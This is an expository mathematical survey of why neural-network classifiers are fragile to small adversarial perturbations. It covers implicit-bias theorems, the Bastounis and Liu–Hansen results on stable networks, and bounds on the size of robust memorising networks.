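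Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates and 3,200 data points, half in each class. Point $i$ has 100 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The table compares three networks that give every point a margin of exactly 1. The first two follow an example by Vardi and colleagues. Rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions does not change its output, so the second column uses the scaling with the smallest norm.

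| Hidden neurons | $\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2$ | Shortest $\ell^2$ change that brings the output to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One per point, with a threshold: $\rho(x_i/50-1)$ | 3,201 | 50 |
| One per point, without a threshold: $\rho(x_i/100)$ | 32 | 2.5 |
| One per class: $\rho$ of the sum of $x_i/100$ over the class | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The most robust network has by far the largest weights. Its threshold needs a constant of size 1, while weights of 0.01 are enough to detect the inputs because the inputs are so large. But the threshold also keeps the other neurons inactive when the input changes slightly. Without it, changing each of 3,200 coordinates by about 0.03 is enough to cancel the third network's output.

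Training need not reach the smallest possible weights, so this comparison alone proves nothing about trained networks. Vardi and colleagues prove that every one-hidden-layer network that satisfies the KKT conditions is fragile in this way. Let $z$ be a suitable multiple of the sum of all plus points minus the sum of all minus points. Subtracting $z$ from any plus point, or adding it to any minus point, flips the network's classification. The length of $z$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$.

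The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which make each neuron's input weights a combination of the data points. In a positive neuron, meaning one with a positive output weight, the plus points have nonnegative coefficients and the minus points have nonpositive ones. In a negative neuron, the signs are reversed. Since the data points are also nearly perpendicular, subtracting $z$ from a plus point lowers the input to every positive neuron and raises the input to every negative one. A negative neuron may be inactive at first, but its input is never far below zero, so the first part of the move activates it. The rest drives the network's output from 1 to −1 or below.

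The perturbation can be short because it contains a small component along every data point. The effects of these components on the output add up in proportion to $m$, while the perturbation's length grows only as $\sqrt m$.

A stable network exists for the same data, with one thresholded neuron for each data point, as in the first row of the table. If no two data points have an inner product above $d/2$, flipping any of this network's answers takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$. By contrast, if about $\sqrt d/\log d$ points lie at random on the sphere, a perturbation of order $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, flips all the answers of a trained network.

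Using a wider network or a different starting point does not make the trained network robust, as long as the loss approaches zero. The same $z$ works for every data point and for every network that gradient flow can converge to. Similarly, in real networks, a single perturbation can disrupt the answers to many images, and perturbations designed for one network often work on another.

The theorem requires fewer data points than coordinates, but experiments suggest that this is a limitation of the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, with as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples (about 32,000 for $d = 1{,}000$). A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still changed the predicted class of every example whose margin was close to the smallest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the data. Increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made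 almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so these networks could only memorise their examples, and the theorem also covers only the training points.

### Clusters: accurate on new data, but still fragile

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to inputs drawn from $k$ clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular and lie at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. Each cluster belongs to one class, and its points scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate. The training set needs about $k\ln^2 d$ examples, enough to include every cluster, and may be much larger than the number of coordinates, $d$.

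In this setting, with high probability, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies almost all new points correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. However, if each class contains a fixed share of the $k$ clusters, a single perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, subtracted from positive points and added to negative ones, flips almost all of these classifications. Another network, with one thresholded neuron per cluster, is just as accurate and almost always withstands any perturbation up to $\sqrt d/8$. With about $\sqrt d$ clusters, and ignoring logarithmic factors, a perturbation of order $d^{1/4}$ is therefore enough to fool the KKT networks, while the other network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ on almost all points.

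The trained network's positive neurons together respond strongly to every plus cluster. This lets them recognise new points from any of these clusters, but it also lets a perturbation act on all the clusters at once.

Accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this problem, so the networks' fragility comes from training. If the clusters are tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is accurate on new points and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

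### Feature averaging

The KKT results describe the limit of infinitely long training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses a finite number of gradient descent steps, starting from small random weights. In its setting, all the neurons of one class learn approximately the average of that class's cluster centres.

Imagine a classifier that separates animals from vehicles. There are eight kinds of each, and feature $x_j$ measures how closely a picture resembles kind $j$. A typical cat has $x_1=1$ and zeros elsewhere. A network that averages features computes

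$$\rho(x_1+\dots+x_8)-\rho(x_9+\dots+x_{16}),$$

which is 1 for the cat. Now lower each animal feature by 0.0625 and raise each vehicle feature by the same amount. Both sums become 0.5 and the output falls to zero, although the length of the change is only 0.25. The picture still resembles a cat about 15 times as much as it resembles any vehicle. A network that computes $2\rho(x_j-0.5)$ for each kind separately, and then adds the animals and subtracts the vehicles, withstands any change shorter than 0.5. With 100 kinds instead of 16, the averaging network would fail at 0.1, while the other would still hold up to 0.5.

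Li and colleagues prove that, once training has averaged the features, accuracy is nearly perfect on clean data and nearly zero under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The proof fixes the output weights, assumes exactly perpendicular cluster centres and requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$. For ten clusters, that is on the order of $10^{10}$ dimensions, but the same averaging appeared in an experiment with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions.

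More detailed labels can prevent this. Suppose each training example is labelled with its cluster, such as "cat" or "truck", and the network learns to predict the cluster. To classify a new input, we add the probabilities of the plus clusters and subtract those of the minus clusters. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant.

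Cluster labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that predicts every cluster almost perfectly but, for each cluster, still mixes in the sum of the centres in that cluster's class. This network is as fragile as before. Gradient descent avoids this solution in their setting, so its implicit bias favours robustness there.

They also tested the idea on images, using ResNet18, a standard deep network. The MNIST task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to tell the first five classes from the other five. On both, networks trained with all ten labels withstood attacks better than networks trained with two. But ten labels are far from enough to make a network robust. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn from all ten, and the one that Mądry and colleagues tested was only 3.5% accurate on perturbed images. Perhaps each class contains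 many clusters, in which case the labels would need to be finer still.

### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the neurons instead of the labels. They replaced the ReLU response $\rho(w^\top x)$ by

$$\frac{\rho(w^\top x)^p}{\|w\|_2^{\,p-1}},$$

which is the ordinary ReLU for $p=1$. For an input of length 1, a higher power multiplies the ReLU response by the $(p-1)$th power of the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$. A neuron therefore responds much more weakly to inputs that are not well aligned with it.

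Early in training, each neuron turns roughly towards directions that increase its total response to the examples of its class. In the animal example, if a neuron with weights of length 1 points at the average of the eight animals, its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt8\approx0.35$. If it points at the cat alone, it responds to the cat with 1 and to the others with 0.

| Power | Total response, average direction | Total response, cat alone |
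| --- | --- | --- |
| $p=1$ | 2.83 | 1 |
| $p=2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $p=3$ | 0.35 | 1 |

Training leads to averaging with the ordinary ReLU and to specialising once the power $p$ is at least 3. If the power were too high, most responses and gradients would be close to zero and training would stall.

Min and Vidal proved how robust two explicit classifiers are. With $K$ perpendicular cluster centres of length 1 and little noise, the averaging classifier fails at perturbations of about $1/\sqrt K$. The classifier with one neuron per cluster and $p\ge2$ withstands perturbations up to about $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$. This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could do better. They only conjectured that training reaches these classifiers, and supported this with partial proofs and simulations. Li and colleagues proved the conjecture for the ordinary ReLU in a slightly different setting.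 According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal have since proved that gradient flow finds robust networks with the higher powers.

Min and Vidal also tested higher powers on real images, using odd and even MNIST digits and Caltech256 photographs regrouped into ten artificial classes. Higher powers again improved robustness, and clean accuracy rose slightly. However, the neurons trained on MNIST did not learn individual digits, so the cluster model's explanation is at most part of the reason. The hidden layer did represent the images in a more varied way, and Min and Vidal suspect that this caused the improvement.

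### A robust limit can be too far away

Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a case where the implicit bias points to the most robust network possible. They trained the two-neuron network

$$\rho(w_1x+b_1)-\rho(w_2x+b_2)$$

on a minus point at −1 and a plus point at 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent with small steps converges to it once both points are on the correct side. But for almost all initial weights, the distance from the boundary to 0 shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

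The boundary moves slowly because it lies at $(b_2-b_1)/(w_1-w_2)$, where the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights and the denominator grows only like $\ln t$. Halving the boundary's distance from zero therefore requires squaring the number of training steps. If training reaches some distance after a thousand steps, it needs roughly a million to halve that distance and a trillion to halve it again.

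Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be just as slow, because they can contain such a pair of neurons. That is plausible, but their proof covers only the two-neuron network. Faster versions of gradient descent exist for linear classifiers, but it is unclear whether they would keep the same bias in a network with hidden layers.

### Stable and unstable networks with the same loss

In 2023, Bastounis and colleagues proved that minimising the loss may not determine whether the resulting network is stable. Their theorem, unlike the 2021 theorem on fixed architectures, concerns problems where the same architecture allows both a stable and an unstable network with zero loss on all training and test data. The two networks can have almost identical weights.

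In their construction, all the data points lie at distance 1 from the origin. With 100 inputs, one version works as follows. On average, half of the data belong to class 1, and all their coordinates are 0.1 or −0.1. These points are the corners of a cube. The others belong to class 0 and have at least one coordinate beyond ±0.2. Consider two networks, each with 200 hidden neurons, two for each coordinate:

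- The unstable network answers 1 if every coordinate lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
- The stable network answers 1 if every coordinate lies between −0.15 and 0.15.

Both networks classify every point correctly. The stable network withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.05. The unstable one has its boundary exactly at the class-1 points, so it still classifies a perturbed class-1 point correctly only if no coordinate moves outwards. A small random perturbation meets this condition with probability $2^{-100}$. Random noise, however weak, therefore makes this network fail on nearly half of the data.

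The two networks differ only in the constants of the hidden layer, $-0.1\kappa$ and $-0.15\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a common scale for the layer. The output layer applies a threshold, so the scale does not affect the answers. Making $\kappa$ small brings the two networks' weights as close together as we like, although the constants still differ by 50% in relative terms. Penalising large weights cannot remove the instability, because shrinking the weights need not change any answers.

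The theorem covers every loss that is zero exactly when the final answer, 0 or 1, is correct. The logistic loss uses the output before the threshold, but it would not favour the stable network here. Before the threshold, both networks output zero at every class-1 point. If both use ReLU and the same $\kappa$, the unstable network's output is further below zero at the class-0 points, so its logistic loss is lower. A very steep network with its boundary just outside the cube could have a logistic loss close to zero and still be almost as fragile.

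Bastounis and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy, but it would have to check the whole ball around each data point, which may be infeasible in high dimension. Even a certificate at every known data point would not be enough. They describe a version of the data in which a few of the $2^{100}$ corners lie exactly on the stable network's boundary, and a sample of realistic size would almost certainly miss those corners.

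This theorem is about which networks exist and does not predict which one gradient descent would find. The results on implicit bias do predict this, but for different data.

### How far do these results reach?

The proofs about implicit bias cover networks with one hidden layer, $\ell^2$ perturbations and data that are close to perpendicular or form well-separated clusters, whereas photographs are much messier. The predicted effect is also limited. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, the size of CIFAR-10 images, the assumptions of Frei and colleagues allow at most about 300 clusters, so trained networks would be up to about 17 times more fragile than necessary, ignoring constants. Feature averaging could explain a substantial part of the fragility of real networks, but the theorems do not establish how much.

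Vardi and colleagues left open whether other training algorithms have a different bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. On data from Gaussian clusters, gradient descent learns a linear classifier with a smaller margin than necessary, while Adam learns a richer, nonlinear one. This is encouraging, but the paper studies misleading features and shifts in the data and does not test adversarial perturbations.

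*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses gradient flow on clustered data for a simplified transformer, the architecture behind language models. The flow minimises the robust loss, so the result supports adversarial training in this setting but does not show what ordinary training would find.

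## Can a network of fixed size be both accurate and stable?

For some problems, a network of fixed size cannot be both accurate and stable at every data point. In 2021, Bastounis and colleagues constructed problems for which a given architecture contains no such network once the data set is large enough, so no training method can find one without changing the network's size. The theorems on implicit bias concern a different case, in which the architecture contains a stable network but training fails to find it.

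### The theorem

The result depends on the order of the choices:

1. Choose a labelling rule $f$ from a certain infinite family. It assigns class 0 or 1 to every point with $d\ge2$ inputs between 0 and 1. Also choose a norm and a perturbation size $\epsilon$, which can be as small as we like.
2. For these choices, there are infinitely many suitable data distributions. Pick one.
3. Choose any architecture with hidden layers of widths $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$, a failure probability $p$ and a whole number $q$. Then draw $r$ training examples and $s$ validation examples, enough to satisfy

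$$r+s\;\ge\; C\max\{p^{-3},\,(qP)^{3/2}\},\qquad P=(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1).$$

The constant $C$ is the same in all cases. With probability above $1-p$, three conclusions hold:

- Some network with this architecture classifies all $r+s$ examples correctly. It therefore minimises every loss that is zero only for a perfect fit.
- Every network $\hat\phi$ with this architecture fails near at least $q$ of the examples. A single perturbation $\eta$, with norm below $\epsilon$ and at most two nonzero coordinates, gives $|g(\hat\phi(x+\eta))-f(x+\eta)|\ge\tfrac12$ at all $q$ of them. Here $g$ is any monotonic function, such as a threshold that turns the output into 0 or 1.
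- Some network $\psi$, generally with a different architecture, is correct everywhere within $\ell^\infty$ distance $(C\max(r,s)/p)^{-4}$ of the examples.

The perturbation never changes the true class, so a network that classifies every example correctly but errs after the perturbation is unstable. The remaining networks are inaccurate even without the perturbation.

Bastounis and colleagues contrast this with the no-free-lunch theorem of learning theory, under which every learning algorithm fails on some problem, though a different algorithm may solve it. In their result, every training method and every architecture fails on the same distribution, although larger architectures need more data before they fail. Two inputs are enough for this failure, whereas in several other impossibility results the instability grows with the number of inputs.

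### Six points and two neurons

In a simple version of the construction, the $k$-th data point has first coordinate $x_1=1/(k+\tfrac12)$. The true class depends only on $x_1$ and alternates between bands: it is 0 between 1/2 and 1, 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on. Each band contains one data point. The second coordinate gives the class away, because it is 0 for class 0 and a tiny number $\delta$ for class 1. For $\delta=0.001$, the first six points are:

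| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.222 | 0.182 | 0.154 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Class | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A single neuron, $\rho(1000\,x_2)$, classifies all six points correctly, and would do the same for infinitely many more. But if we subtract 0.001 from $x_2$ at the class-1 points, its output there drops from 1 to 0.

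Consider any network with one hidden layer of two neurons. After the perturbation, all six points lie on the line $x_2=0$. Along this line the output is a piecewise linear function of $x_1$, and each neuron can bend it in at most one place, so it has at most three pieces. Each piece crosses the threshold of 1/2 at most once, so the classification switches at most three times. Six alternating labels need five switches, so the network must misclassify at least one point. If it classified the original data correctly, any mistake is at a class-1 point, because the class-0 points have not moved.

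A larger network can avoid this by ignoring $x_2$ and building a bump over each class-1 band. For the second point, four neurons suffice:

$$20\big(\rho(x_1-0.31)-\rho(x_1-0.36)-\rho(x_1-0.44)+\rho(x_1-0.49)\big).$$

This function is 1 between 0.36 and 0.44, and 0 below 0.31 and above 0.49. Three such bumps, with twelve neurons in total, give the correct answer at all six points. If the bumps are well placed, the answers can stay correct for perturbations up to about 0.011, the distance from the sixth point to the edge of its band.

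### The general proof

The same counting works for deeper networks. Each neuron in the second layer can bend the output once on every piece from the first layer, and the same holds for each later layer, so there are at most $P$ pieces along the line. Two hidden layers of ten neurons give at most 121. Among $3mP$ points with alternating labels, some piece must contain at least $3m$ consecutive points. The network's answer switches at most once on that piece, so at least $m$ of its answers there are wrong.

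The alternating points come from the data distribution, which gives points $2j-1$ and $2j$ the same probability, proportional to $j^{-3/2}$. These probabilities fall slowly enough that a sample of $n$ examples contains on the order of $n^{2/3}$ different points. With high probability, at least a fifth of the neighbouring pairs contain points from different classes. The number of pieces stays fixed as the sample grows, so a large enough sample has more class changes than the network can reproduce. The condition on $r+s$ has the exponent 3/2 because $n^{2/3}$ has to exceed a multiple of $qP$.

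For the $\ell^\infty$ norm, $\delta$ is half of $\epsilon$, so smaller harmful perturbations require a different distribution, with a fainter clue to the label. Adding different tiny shifts of $x_1$ to the perturbation gives the infinitely many harmful perturbations in the full statement. According to Bastounis and colleagues, similar results hold for variants of ReLU that let part of a negative signal through.

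They interpret the proof as showing that trained networks are unstable because a successful network learns a feature that predicts the class well but is itself unstable, like $x_2$. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training finds it. The weight on $x_2$ has to reach about $1/\delta$, while its gradient is proportional to $\delta$. For a linear model with squared loss and $\delta=0.001$, learning this weight takes about a million times as many steps as for an input of size 1. A real training run might well stop long before then, leaving the network inaccurate.

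### Can adversarial training help?

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adversarial training cannot solve the problem while the architecture stays fixed. This follows from the second conclusion, which covers every network with that architecture, however it was trained. They also write that adversarial training "will reduce the performance if it increases the stability". That claim is too strong, because a network can become much more stable in this problem without losing any accuracy.

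To see this, use 100 neurons to build a zigzag function $h(x_1)$ that is large and positive at the class-1 points among the first 100, large and negative at the class-0 points among them, and zero at all later points. Then add one more neuron:

$$h(x_1)+\rho(x_2/\delta).$$

With a threshold of 1/2, this network classifies every data point correctly. At the first 100 points, the zigzag outweighs $x_2$, so small changes in $x_2$ don't affect the classification. The classification of later points still depends on $x_2$, but they make up only about 11% of the examples because the distribution favours the early points. The single neuron $\rho(x_2/\delta)$ is just as accurate but isn't stable at any data point.

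The table gives the figures for other sizes, assuming that $\delta$ is small compared with the bands. The "zigzag alone" ignores $x_2$ and outputs 0 at all later points, which is right half the time. The last column uses $q=1$, $p=\tfrac12$ and the smallest value of $C$ that the proof allows, about 4 million.

| Hidden neurons | Zigzag plus $x_2$: accurate | Zigzag plus $x_2$: accurate and stable | Zigzag alone: accurate and stable | Examples needed for the theorem |
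| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 100% | 67% | 84% | 160 million |
| 101 | 100% | 89% | 95% | 4 billion |
| 1,001 | 100% | 97% | 98% | 130 billion |
| 10,001 | 100% | 99% | 99.5% | 4 trillion |

Adversarial training optimises for accuracy under perturbation, so it would favour the zigzag alone. With 101 neurons, that would lower accuracy on unperturbed data by about 5 points. The claim about reduced performance therefore describes the likely outcome here, but the loss is small and shrinks as the network grows. The theorem rules out a perfect network of fixed size, but it allows one that is accurate and stable on 99% of the examples.

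### Does more data make things worse?

The condition on $r+s$ allows a single validation example and any number of training examples. With enough training data, the failures must include training examples, so a network can misclassify inputs extremely close to ones it was trained on. Bastounis and colleagues infer that more data cannot solve the problem and may make it worse.

The number of failures grows with the sample size. With a thousand times as much data, the theorem guarantees only a hundred times as many distinct points with harmful perturbations. For a given network, the chance that a new example is unstable does not depend on the sample size, so more data makes things worse only if the network must be stable at every example. The 101-neuron network in the table is unstable on about 11% of examples, whether there are a thousand or a trillion.

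The theorem also fixes the architecture before the sample size. In practice, people usually know roughly how much data they have when they choose an architecture, and they tend to use larger networks for larger data sets. If the sample is fixed first, a large enough network can always be both accurate and stable on it, as Petersen and Zech's existence result already implies. In the present construction, four neurons per class-1 data point are enough. The theorem therefore supports the claim that network size must vary with the data, but it gives no reason to think that the networks people use are too small.

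### How small is the stable radius?

For 1,000 training examples and no more than 1,000 validation examples, the guaranteed radius of the stable network is

$$\Big(\frac{1000\,C}{p}\Big)^{-4}=10^{-12}\,\frac{p^4}{C^4}.$$

Even without the constant, that is at most a trillionth. With $C$ equal to 4 million, it is below $4\times10^{-39}$. Standard computer arithmetic cannot distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by less than about $10^{-16}$. With this $C$, the theorem does not apply to 1,000 examples, because even the smallest possible network requires about 11 million.

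Most of this is slack in the proof, but the fourth power comes from the problem itself. The probabilities fall so slowly that the highest point number among $n$ examples is typically on the order of $n^2$. The band around point $k$ is about $1/k^2$ wide, so the band around the highest-numbered point typically has a width on the order of $n^{-4}$. For 1,000 examples, the highest number is typically around 2.4 million, and the band there is about $2\times10^{-13}$ wide. No classifier can be correct and stable beyond the edge of that band, because the true class changes there.

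The second and third conclusions therefore concern perturbations of different sizes. The size of the harmful perturbation is fixed before the sample is drawn, while the guaranteed radius shrinks as the sample grows. So the theorem may guarantee that the stable network resists only perturbations far smaller than those that make the other networks fail. In this construction, the stable network still resists the harmful perturbations, because they change $x_1$ by less than the guaranteed radius and the network's output does not depend on $x_2$. This depends on the details of the proof and does not follow from the theorem as stated.

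### A fixed radius changes the answer

The shrinking radius turns out to be essential. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, prove that, for any classification rule on a closed and bounded region and any distance $t>0$, a single network is correct at every point more than $t$ from the decision boundary. One hidden layer is enough if it can be as wide as necessary. Alternatively, for two classes, a width of $d+4$ is enough if the network can be as deep as necessary. (Anders Hansen is an author of both this paper and the 2021 one.)

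Suppose we require stability within a fixed radius $R$, and consider only data points whose true class is constant within that distance. If we apply the theorem with $t$ slightly below $R$, the network is correct at all these data points. If we take $t=R/2$, it is also correct at every point less than $R/2$ away from them. We must first extend the labels slightly beyond the edges of the region, because Liu and Hansen count those edges as part of the decision boundary. The size of this network depends on the labelling rule and on $R$, but not on the number of examples.

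For example, in the 2021 problem with $R=10^{-6}$, only the first 706 points are far enough from the edges of their bands for a correct classifier to be stable to radius $R$. These points account for about 96% of the examples. A zigzag network with roughly 700 neurons classifies them all correctly and withstands perturbations up to nearly $R$, however large the sample is. The network fails in the 2021 theorem only because the theorem includes points in ever thinner bands, where no correct classifier could be stable to that radius.

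Tests of image classifiers usually fix the radius in advance, for instance at 8 brightness levels out of 255. If the true classes of all the images are constant within that distance, some network of fixed size can be accurate and stable to almost half that distance on any number of them. The network may be impractically large, since Liu and Hansen give no bound on its width or depth. Even so, its existence seems to me the most serious limitation of the 2021 result as an explanation of why real image classifiers are fragile.

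### Measuring average stability

Liu and Hansen also propose a measure called class stability, which adds up the distance to the decision boundary over the whole region:

$$S(f)=\int_M h_f(x)\,dx,\qquad h_f(x)=\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest point of another class}.$$

Class stability was introduced because the usual measure of sensitivity, the Lipschitz constant, is infinite for every rule that jumps between classes on a connected region. The Lipschitz constant therefore cannot distinguish a rule with one clean boundary from one whose classes are mixed together everywhere. Class stability is positive for the first rule and zero for the second.

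The thin bands of the 2021 problem contribute little to this measure. If we ignore the edges of the unit square, the band between 1/2 and 1 supplies about 93% of the rule's class stability. Liu and Hansen's second theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer can come as close as we like to the class stability of any measurable rule on a closed and bounded region. The same network can also match the rule at any finite list of points a positive distance from the boundary, while disagreeing with it only on a set of arbitrarily small volume. But because class stability is an average, a network can score well on it and still fail at rare points, and the 2021 theorem is about exactly those failures. Which measure is better depends on whether an attacker can choose the input.

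### Less artificial data

The 2021 distributions were constructed only to prove the theorem. Their data lie on a countable set of points, and a second coordinate reveals the class. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, reach a related conclusion for more natural data, using a version of class stability averaged over the data distribution. They assume isoperimetry, which means that a function changing slowly with the input is rarely far from its average. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere have this property. Under their conditions, a classifier that fits $n$ examples with only about $n$ parameters must have low class stability, and a close fit with high stability requires on the order of $nd$ parameters.

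This supports the idea that network size should grow with the data, but it does not extend the 2021 theorem. Von Berg and colleagues assume that even the best available classifier makes some errors on new data, for instance because some labels are wrong, and that the trained classifier has a noticeably lower error rate than this on its training examples. The first assumption fails in the 2021 problem, where a single neuron classifies all data correctly.

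Instability may also have sources other than fixed size, since the 2023 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues concerns architectures that do contain a stable network. The 2021 paper does not call instability incurable. Bastounis and colleagues write that overcoming it will require a change of methodology, and their theorem points to letting the architecture depend on the data.

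## How large must a robust network be?

If the architecture may depend on the data, the known answers to how large the network must be range from a few hundred weights to more than $10^{100}$ for a data set the size of MNIST. These answers don't contradict each other, because each applies to a different task.

Below, $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of inputs and $p$ the number of weights. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Most of the bounds hold only up to constants and logarithmic factors, so figures computed from them are rough.

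### Fitting the points without robustness

If robustness doesn't matter, a network can fit its training data with very few weights. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that about $\sqrt n$ weights are enough to fit any $n$ points that satisfy a mild separation condition, or roughly 245 weights for MNIST. Up to logarithmic factors, no smaller number works for every labelling, because a ReLU network with $p$ weights can produce every labelling of at most about $p^2$ points.

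However, these weights must be extremely precise. There are $2^n$ ways to assign two classes to $n$ points, so the weights must hold at least $n$ bits in total. With 245 weights, each must hold about 245 bits, while ordinary weights have 32 or fewer.

### Staying constant around each point

Robust memorisation requires a network to give the right answer at every training point and everywhere within a given radius $\mu$ of it. As before, $\mu$ must be below $\lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest distance between points of different classes.

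Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, reach every radius below this limit. They number the classes 1, 2 and so on, measure distance in the $\ell^\infty$ norm, and build one function for each training point $x_i$ with class $y_i$:

$$E_i(x)=y_i-\frac{y_i}{\lambda-2\mu}\sum_{j=1}^d\big(\rho(x_{ij}-x_j-\mu)+\rho(x_j-x_{ij}-\mu)\big).$$

Within distance $\mu$ of $x_i$ the sum is zero, so $E_i=y_i$. In the ball around a point of another class, at least one coordinate differs from the same coordinate of $x_i$ by $\lambda-\mu$ or more. The sum is then at least $\lambda-2\mu$, so $E_i$ is zero or negative. The network outputs the largest of the $E_i$, which is the correct class in every ball.

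As the radius approaches the limit, the weights grow without bound. Suppose there is one input variable, with a class-1 point at 0 and a class-2 point at 1. For $\mu=0.4$, the output has to climb from 1 to 2 as the input goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and the factor $1/(\lambda-2\mu)$ is 5. For $\mu=0.49$, the factor is 50.

The network goes through the training points one after another and compares all $d$ coordinates each time. This requires $(n-1)(12d+5)+2$ nonzero weights, or about 565 million for MNIST, spread over 120,001 layers. Such a network is impractical, but an algorithm can construct it in polynomial time.

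### How the count depends on the radius

A network needs fewer weights to be robust at a smaller radius. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) bounds the number of weights in terms of the ratio $r=\mu/(\lambda/2)$, which lies between 0 and 1, using the $\ell^2$ norm. The table applies these bounds to data sets with the dimensions of MNIST, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The lower bounds are for the worst data set of that size, so MNIST itself may need fewer weights.

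| Ratio $r$ | Weights needed in the worst case | Weights that suffice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{-7}$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.1 | 7,200 | 3.7 million |
| 0.5 | 155,000 | 2.3 billion |
| Close to 1 | 620,000 | 37 billion |

In the first row, robustness requires no extra weights. About $\sqrt n$ suffice, plus $d$ for reading the inputs. But this holds only for $r\le 1/(5n\sqrt d)$, a bound of about one ten-millionth for MNIST.

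The construction for tiny radii projects the data to about $\log n$ dimensions and lays a grid over them. If each ball lies inside a single cell, the network can replace each input with the number of its cell and then fit those numbers with the $\sqrt n$ method. The balls have to be very small because all $n$ of them must avoid the cell walls.

In the second row, some balls cross the walls, and the network may be wrong on an arbitrarily small fraction of a ball. Random noise would rarely land in that fraction, but an attacker can search for it. Kim and colleagues remove the error by adding neurons whose output jumps between two values, which is impossible in a pure ReLU network.

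For larger radii, the projection can make the balls overlap, because going from $d$ to $m$ dimensions shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/d}$ but doesn't shrink the radius of a ball. To keep the balls apart, $m$ must be on the order of $r^2d$. Each layer then has about $r^4d^2$ weights, so a network with about $n$ layers has about $nr^4d^2$ weights in total.

An example shows that the width $r^2d$ is also necessary. It has one point of class 2 at the origin and $d$ points of class 1 at distance 1 along the coordinate axes. If the first layer has $m$ neurons, there is a subspace of dimension at least $d-m$ along which moving the input does not change the layer's output. The squared distances from the $d$ axis points to this subspace add up to at most $m$, so some axis point lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of it. If $r$ is larger than that, the ball of radius $r$ around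 this point contains an input with the same first-layer output as an input in the ball around the origin. The network must then misclassify one of the two. With $d=784$ and $r=0.5$, the first layer needs at least 196 neurons.

*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) reports that seven neurons per layer are enough to memorise $n$ samples without robustness, but proves that robustness to perturbations within a small fixed radius requires a width proportional to $\log n$.

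The last two rows exceed the 565 million weights of Yu and colleagues' network, which works for every ratio, because Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices, while Yu and colleagues count only the nonzero ones. With the zeros included, Yu and colleagues' network needs on the order of $nd^2$ weights. The gap between the two columns is still very large. Kim and colleagues note that it closes for all ratios when there are at least about as many inputs as examples, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have far more examples than inputs.

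### Smooth fits of noisy data

Between the balls, a robust memoriser may change as steeply as it likes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study functions that change slowly everywhere. They measure this by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Their law of robustness concerns labels between −1 and 1 that contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If a function with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, then with high probability

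$$\text{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The inputs are scaled to have length about 1. With $p=n$ and a constant level of noise, the Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. Reducing the Lipschitz constant to about 1 requires on the order of $nd$ parameters.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, which bounds how often a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ strays from its average:

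$$\text{Prob}\{|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\}\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

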